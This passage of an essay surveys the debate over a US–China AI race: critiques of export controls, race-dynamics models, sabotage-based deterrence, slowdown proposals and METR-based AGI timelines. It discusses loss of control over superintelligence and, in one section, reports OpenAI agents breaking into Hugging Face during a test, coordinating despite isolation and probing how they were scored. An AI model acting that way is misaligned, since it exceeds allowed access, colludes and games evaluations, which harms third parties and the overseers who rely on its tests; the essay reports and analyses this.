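Finally, the officials who run the controls often know too little about who is buying a product and what for, and they have to guess which technologies will matter in five years. Farrell and Shalizi's account of bureaucracy helps explain the difficulty, because an agency has to work with simple categories that leave out most of the detail. A list of forbidden chips is one such category, and engineers can design chips that fall just outside it. Farrell and Newman think that the Trump administration has made things worse by gutting the government's capacity to analyse information and coordinate policy.

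All four problems take time to weaken controls. They make permanent control very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that controls cannot delay rivals by two or three years, and advocates such as Chhabra expect only a delay. The problems also affect some technologies much more than others. A researcher can reveal an algorithm in a phone call, while a rival might need many years to copy a factory for advanced chips.

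Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation would make society less resilient even if controls worked, because it would concentrate the market and leave everyone relying on a few systems that could fail together.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", replied to six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. It expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. It thinks most calculations about what AI cannot do will stop mattering after that.

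**Advanced AI will spread slowly.** The Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest will set the pace. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who asks a chatbot now and then does not necessarily rely on it. The Project is more convincing when it argues that the users who matter most are AI labs, governments and armed forces. A lab can use its newest model for AI research straight away, however slowly hospitals adopt AI.

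**Progress has speed limits.** Self-driving cars took decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The Project concludes that the delay came from how much data current AI needs, and that future AI may need far less. A commenter objected that people may be born with useful abilities that took evolution a very long time to produce. Faster learning also wouldn't shorten a drug trial much. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. The Project agrees, but points out that gradual change can still be dangerously fast.

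**Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.** Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. The Project replies that size is also hard to define, yet a jumbo jet is clearly bigger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The Project sees no reason why the limit should fall exactly at human ability, though it admits that forecasting may be close to a limit. A fair contest could settle both predictions, unlike most claims in this debate.

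**Control is enough without alignment.** Narayanan and Kapoor would rely heavily on auditing and monitoring AI systems and on downstream defences, such as filters for fraudulent emails. The Project would use these methods too, but mainly to gain time while AI is near human level. It thinks they would work about as poorly against a hostile superintelligence as ordinary computer security does against Mossad, Israel's spy agency.

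**Speculative risks deserve less weight.** Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. They count catastrophic misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, as speculative. The Project objects that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not call speculative. It compares their view to that of people in early 2020 who dismissed the danger of a Covid pandemic because nobody had proved it yet.

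Narayanan and Kapoor do not say when something stranger than normal technology might arrive. The Project guesses that they have 50 to 100 years in mind, and argues that even on that timeline, it would be wrong to leave the problem to the next generation.

The Project also doubts that wider access to AI would help governments respond to surprises. A government trying to cut off terrorists' money, for example, would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. In its view, actual nonproliferation efforts mostly regulate companies or involve treaties, perhaps one in which America and China both agree to slow down. It also strongly criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for leaving out military competition. The armed forces depend on AI from civilian companies, so fear of a military rival will affect how governments treat those companies. This omission is the weakest point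 in Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because military competition is what worries Washington most.

### Where the sceptics stand in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor now put much more emphasis on rapid progress. On 10 November they and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a non-profit that will study AI's progress and its effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change.

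They are also less willing to accept that pace. They criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from disruption, and complain that some still resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. When told that clinical trials will slow AI's contribution to medicine, they want to ask how to make the trials faster. If such reforms succeeded, one of their own reasons for expecting AI's effects to be slow would become weaker.

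Kapoor and colleagues now base their doubts about AI self-improvement on experiments. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that AI could not yet do all of a researcher's job, but the result could soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. Kapoor and Narayanan also helped write a paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), which proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on nonproliferation.

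Farrell has changed his view less. In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) still denies that AI is an individual intelligence in the making, "because it really isn't". But he and Shalizi now have to explain agents that solve major problems in mathematics and hack into other people's websites, and they reject the idea that models only parrot what people have said. Sahay's (2026) summary of his views in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* suggests that he remains sceptical that change will be fast, because earlier industrial revolutions took decades. He can imagine a few companies running AI like a utility, or a chaotic world of open-weight models, which anyone can download and governments would struggle to regulate. AI run like a utility would be much easier to control than his earlier remarks about future technologies suggested.

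It is not clear whether Horowitz, Kahn or Lindsay have changed their minds.

Schmidt has changed his position more than once. Early in 2025 he expected AI to reach the level of the world's top scientists, probably by the end of the decade. A few months later he and Xu warned against the obsession with AGI. In October 2026 he said China's lag in AI had shrunk from one or two years to about six months, according to China Daily's Chinese-language report *谷歌前CEO* (2026). He predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models. He also said that the competition was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy, views far from the consensus Farrell credits him with creating.

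Schmidt may also have changed his mind about AGI again. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, reports in its headline that he said recursive self-improvement is "happening now". A blog headline is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, Schmidt now thinks that AI has begun to improve itself and that the United States should cooperate with China anyway.

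## The case that AGI is close and racing is a mistake

Some opponents of a race agree with Aschenbrenner about how soon AGI will arrive and how powerful it will be, but think this makes racing more dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three ways a race could go wrong for the United States: a rival could get there first, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI they build. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new and would be a disaster for the winner as well as the loser.

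### Cutting corners to win

The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

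Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels where no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster, with an enmity of 1 for bitter rivals and 0.5 for milder ones:

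| What each team knows | Two bitter rivals | Five bitter rivals | Two milder rivals | Five milder rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding more teams usually makes the race more dangerous. A team's carelessness only hurts it if it wins, and with more rivals it is less likely to win by being careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks. An exception is when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners, and adding teams makes this even more likely.

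More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 points ahead of a bitter rival, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Teams that don't know anyone's capability can't react to a close contest, so they plan for an average one.

The model partly supports Aschenbrenner's case for a wide lead, because a leader who is a full point ahead takes no risks. But a close race is extremely dangerous in the model, and most people think America's real lead is a matter of months.

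Armstrong and his co-authors left out treaties and sabotage, and they assumed that a disaster could be no worse than losing to a bitter rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it somewhat less, each may pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. If they are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. Roussel and colleagues admit there currently seems to be little room for a pause, but they think growing fear of losing control is creating more.

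### The Manhattan Trap

A government would race to superintelligence only if it believed that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that its rivals understood this too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both beliefs for the sake of argument, and also assume that governments care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who believes these things should be afraid of racing.

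The first danger is war. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, Beijing and Moscow would see an American project as a threat to their survival, and they might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished. America could avoid this if its rivals had not realised how important superintelligence was, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, but its rivals would probably notice the enormous data centres and the electricity they used. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would take a very close race, with no time to spare for safety. Good security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the work, but that would give it more reason to attack.

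The second danger is losing control of the AI. A lead would probably become decisive only if AI improved too quickly for rivals to keep up, and engineers would then have the least time to check that their methods of control still worked. An AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces could presumably defeat its own country's too.

The third is the danger to American democracy. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner worries that AI could make a Chinese dictator impossible to remove. Katzke and Futerman think a rushed and secret American project could lead to something similar in the United States.

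This is a strong objection to Aschenbrenner's version of the strategy, but a much weaker one to the version Biden's officials describe. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Someone could accept their whole argument and still want to keep advanced chips from China's armed forces.

Katzke and Futerman also think a race is avoidable. They think superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival is doing the same, so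 inspections would not have to be very reliable.

That conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, a government would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back. If it were worth less than 2, both sides would race regardless, putting them back in a prisoner's dilemma. The research organisation RAND used that comparison in *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a newsletter about one of its studies. The disagreement is more about how bad a race would be than about game theory.

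When Root (2026) added shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, those risks could create conditions for cooperation. People seem to reason in much the same way. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended measures to counter China's progress.

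Verification may be harder than Katzke and Futerman hope. They accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because inspectors could hardly tell military AI from civilian AI and would learn too many secrets while trying. They think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. But American companies train their most capable models to sell them, so the same data centre could be producing both an ordinary product and a step towards superintelligence.

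### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants to use the threat of attack to discourage racing. In 2025 he, Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that echoes the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain the reasoning in a reply to critics:

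1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not rely on its promises, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. They would want to stop the project before it succeeded.
3. They could probably do so. The biggest data centres are hard to hide underground, most labs have poor security, and the supply of chips is fragile. A rival could begin by secretly spoiling a training run and, if that failed, go as far as destroying buildings.
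4. A government that expected this would see little point in making a bid for dominance.

MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which works by threatening retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to America's efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They expect rivals to consider sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. To reduce the danger, they want governments to agree on a ladder of responses from mild to severe, keep talking about what would trigger each one, and let others verify what their data centres are doing. They also want governments to avoid protecting data centres in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation.

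All of this requires each side to know roughly how far the other has progressed. Jason Ross Arnold doubts they could, and gives several reasons in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter just as much, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to respond. Rivals would have to watch at least a dozen American labs that work on frontier models, some at several sites. A spy who can monitor a project closely can probably also steal from it, which would make the rivalry worse.

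Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips and ordering sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they could miss a new design for AI models and let China reach superintelligence first. There may be a further problem, because in Armstrong and his co-authors' model, teams took more risks when they knew more about each other. But those teams couldn't sabotage a rival, so we can't use the model to judge which effect would be stronger.

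Other critics doubt that the threat is believable. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that giving up an AI programme leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it might as well carry on. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious red line at which a rival's progress would justify an attack, and each side would be close to paranoid about the other.

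Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do draw a red line, at the point where a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise red lines. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, but no rival has taken down its power grid. Even if the threat of sabotage did not stop a determined government, it could make the project more expensive and push it towards safer methods. They also think many of the dangers that critics blame on MAIM come from the race itself.

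That last point is fair, because a frightened government might attack a rival's data centres with or without a written doctrine. But the comparison with the power grid is weaker, because everyone would notice a blackout, while AI research takes place inside a company's computers. By Chhabra's account, Anthropic's engineers were already using its coding model for most of their work in 2025. A foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell when the remaining human work was no longer needed.

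### Riding it out

Another approach is to make the United States harder to hurt. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose helping the American AI industry withstand an attack and preparing defences against whatever military abilities AI gives a rival. They want neither to win the race nor to slow it down. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster and keep as many options open as possible, whatever course AI takes.

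Mazarr proposes a similar plan, Resilient Equilibrium. He thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. Nuclear peace depended on each side being able to strike back after an attack, which left neither with a good reason to strike first. He wants America and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. America would also disperse and harden its data centres while investing enough to avoid falling far behind. He and Hendrycks disagree most directly about hardening, because MAIM requires data centres to remain vulnerable.

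America could do much of this without China's help, and better protection for power stations and computer networks would be useful even if AGI took decades. But Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps, with time to adapt between them. If AI instead improved itself over a few months, the defences could be out of date before they were finished. Hardening data centres would also not stop the AI inside them from escaping its makers' control, although Mazarr's plan does include work on alignment and control.

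### Slowing down

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this delay but does not predict it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would slow research, force labs to be more open, and spread power among more companies and countries. It would also ban the rapid progress that could come from automating AI research. If the deal between the two governments broke down, they would destroy computing power built since it began, partly through kill switches controlled by the other side.

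In the race model, more competitors usually meant more danger, but those teams were free to cut corners. Here a treaty would restrain them, so spreading AI more widely may not add the same danger. It would also help with Katzke and Futerman's worry that a single project would give a few people too much power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a stricter approach. It would halt dangerous advances until AI could progress without such risks, while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

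Amodei's proposals are much more modest, but they carry extra weight because in January 2025 he had argued for keeping America ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in September, partly because AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He still thought that refusing to build AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of his call.

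On 30 November Amodei followed this with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of reporting by Axios, gives the main ones. Labs would have to assess risks, accept independent audits and let outside evaluators work inside the company. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and the government could block training or a release.

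The wait is aimed at the research feedback loop, which Hendrycks and Khoja also chose as their red line and which the AI Futures Project would ban. Anthropic has already adopted a version of this wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days, and that it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

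David Sacks, Trump's adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that big companies would get rules written to suit themselves. He had already said in September that labs were free to slow down on their own (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm, than make companies get government approval. He told CBS that the fears were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

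Sacks is right to be suspicious of a leading company that asks for rules. Karpf (2026) shares this suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown. But Karpf would give the companies less power to regulate themselves, while Sacks would let them set the pace. Telling a worried lab to slow down alone also doesn't solve the basic problem in the race model, that a more careful team may lose to a less careful one. Lawsuits can make a company pay for a faulty product, but they would be little use after a war or a permanent loss of control.

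### Would the winner control what it built?

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated and found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and worked together on the attack. They mostly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

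One of the world's leading AI companies could not keep its own agents inside a test. The agents were trying to find out how the test was scored, which is very different from trying to take over the world, but it is hard to be confident that such a company would control something far more capable, especially in a hurry. Aschenbrenner would probably treat the incident as another reason for a bigger lead, which would allow time to fix such problems. But so far the labs have asked for a slower pace and the White House has refused.

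Roussel and colleagues cite evidence that people take the danger seriously. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A poll found that 64% of Americans did not want anyone to develop superintelligence until its makers had shown it was safe and controllable. But governments would have to agree to a pause, and their fears may be quite different from those of researchers or voters.

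### What if China doesn't slow down?

Supporters of racing mainly respond that a slowdown would give China the lead. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, it cited Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

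The longer a slowdown lasts, the more of its lead America would lose. If China is about six months behind, as Schmidt now thinks, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a third to a half of that lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. But the wait would apply again to every new model, and an American law would not bind Chinese companies. No country could delay superintelligence for ten years on its own, so the AI Futures Project's plan needs China's agreement from the start.

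Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might race even if it feared extinction. Suppose American officials think that a superintelligence they built would have a 10% chance of escaping their control, and that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, an outcome they consider just as bad. On those numbers they should build it. But they should hold back if a treaty could reduce the chance of China building one to 5%, or if rushing raised their own risk of losing control to 30%. So even if a slowdown helps China, that may not justify a race, and much depends on whether China would hold back too.

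## How close AGI is

Sceptics disagree with everyone else about when AGI will arrive. In 2025, advocates of racing and people who want to slow down gave much the same dates. Pottinger and Amodei said 2027, Chhabra said within three years, and the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027" was at least as bold.

The sceptics were mostly less specific. Farrell gave no date, and Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI's effects, rather than its progress, would be slow. Lindsay, who put the chance of AGI at roughly zero even for 2041, deserves some credit for naming years, because a forecast without a date is hard to prove wrong.

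### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measurement of progress comes from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. It introduced the idea of a time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where "length" means how long a skilled person would need. The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, has four steps:

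1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
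3. It runs an AI agent on every task six times, and reviewers check whether the agent cheated.
4. It fits a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, the chance of success is roughly 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, and not how long an AI can work alone, as people often assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed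 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 the best model's time horizon was about an hour. By January 2026 it was about five hours, and that month Cotra guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The next model's horizon was about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought the guess was much too conservative. But METR was running out of hard tasks. Its 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

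METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. So Cotra's January guess was close after all, although scores on the new tasks aren't strictly comparable with a forecast about the old ones. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

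An increase from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months is a doubling about every four months, so the 3.6-month figure is plausible. If that pace continued, models would complete half of the tasks that take a person a working month by about September 2027, and half of those that take a working year by autumn 2028.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could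 not test.

The measure also leaves out much of what people do at work. The people METR times start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew it might be much faster. METR found that time horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed widely in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

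### What OpenAI's agents do unaided

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported more modest results than the word "intern" might suggest. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents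 ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

Agents succeed about half the time at tasks of around three hours inside OpenAI, but at tasks of up to 27 hours in METR's tests. The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap undermines the forecasts. According to his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), extrapolations from METR's data at 80% reliability give task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's own results and 41 times longer than Google's. For the original AI 2027 scenario, he puts both ratios above 110. He also thinks the gap is growing.

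Naam is right that nobody should read METR's 27 hours as a description of office work. But part of the gap probably comes from which tasks researchers give agents. They may try an agent on something they aren't sure it can do, and some research tasks may be impossible for anyone. Critics have also suggested to Naam that Anthropic could be far ahead of the companies he studied. He had little Anthropic data to check this, and he blames the company for not publishing more.

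OpenAI's figures fit rapid growth better than Naam suggests. If METR's type of curve also describes OpenAI's tasks, and *b* is 1 (making the 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% one), then a rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of the same length means that the horizon nearly tripled in seven months, doubling about every four and a half months. A steeper curve would give slower growth, and Naam, who looked at 80% reliability between June and October, found much slower growth than the forecasts implied. But it is quite possible that AI is much worse at real research than METR's tests suggest and is still improving almost as fast.

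### A sudden drop in pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before its developers train it to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

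In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. On OpenAI's scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

AI might be speeding up the research, but there is a simpler explanation for the recent improvement. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it produced a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, OpenAI was mostly catching up, and the improvement should slow down once it has used up the backlog. The post treats this as the default explanation, but does not claim to be certain.

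Loss also misses much of what makes current models useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two broader capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. A sceptic has good reason to give the drop in loss less weight than the time horizons.

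### Mathematics went much faster than almost anyone expected

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems, the Navier-Stokes problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

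Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names Eric Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted this. When Schmidt did so in July 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI companies' claims, called it "pure fantasy". Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new insights.

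Mathematics suits AI training unusually well because computers can check proofs, which lets a model practise on an enormous number of problems and learn from every attempt. Computers can't check a breakthrough in history or military strategy this way. Even so, AI has solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so it is very hard to argue that it can only repeat what people already know.

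### How the forecasts have changed

The biggest recent shift in forecasts followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gave outsiders their first detailed estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

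Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. METR also says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

A pseudonymous blogger offers an alternative explanation in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. The blogger suggests that both jumps may have the same cause, since each company sped up only once. If so, AI's contribution is smaller than METR guessed, and there may not be another jump soon.

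The AI Futures Project took METR's estimate largely at face value and sharply shortened its forecasts five days after the report came out. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two things:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. All the forecasters now think it will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. Until then, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.
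- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** This is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. It is a higher standard than AGI.

Lifland and colleagues estimated in several ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in straight lines gave dates in the second half of 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, which assumes that automation speeds up further automation, gave a median of February 2027 when they used the current speed-up, and a later date when they also included the small speed-up from May.

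The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it first appears, because several of the methods rely on the same few months of data from Anthropic. The forecasters had also just been badly surprised, since in August even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. They say they wrote the update quickly and that it may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusions.

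Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes AI automating AI research from the intelligence explosion that might follow. After reading the METR report, he was strongly convinced that automated research was closer than he had thought, but his expectation of an intelligence explosion rose only moderately. Labs may run short of computing power for experiments, no matter how many AI systems they have doing research.

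The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. OpenAI's target date of March 2028 is close to Sentinel's, but it is for an automated researcher that works under human supervision, which is far less capable than a system that would lead a company to fire its researchers.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress much more often than they have overestimated it, which is some reason to take the early dates seriously. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six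 to 18 months.

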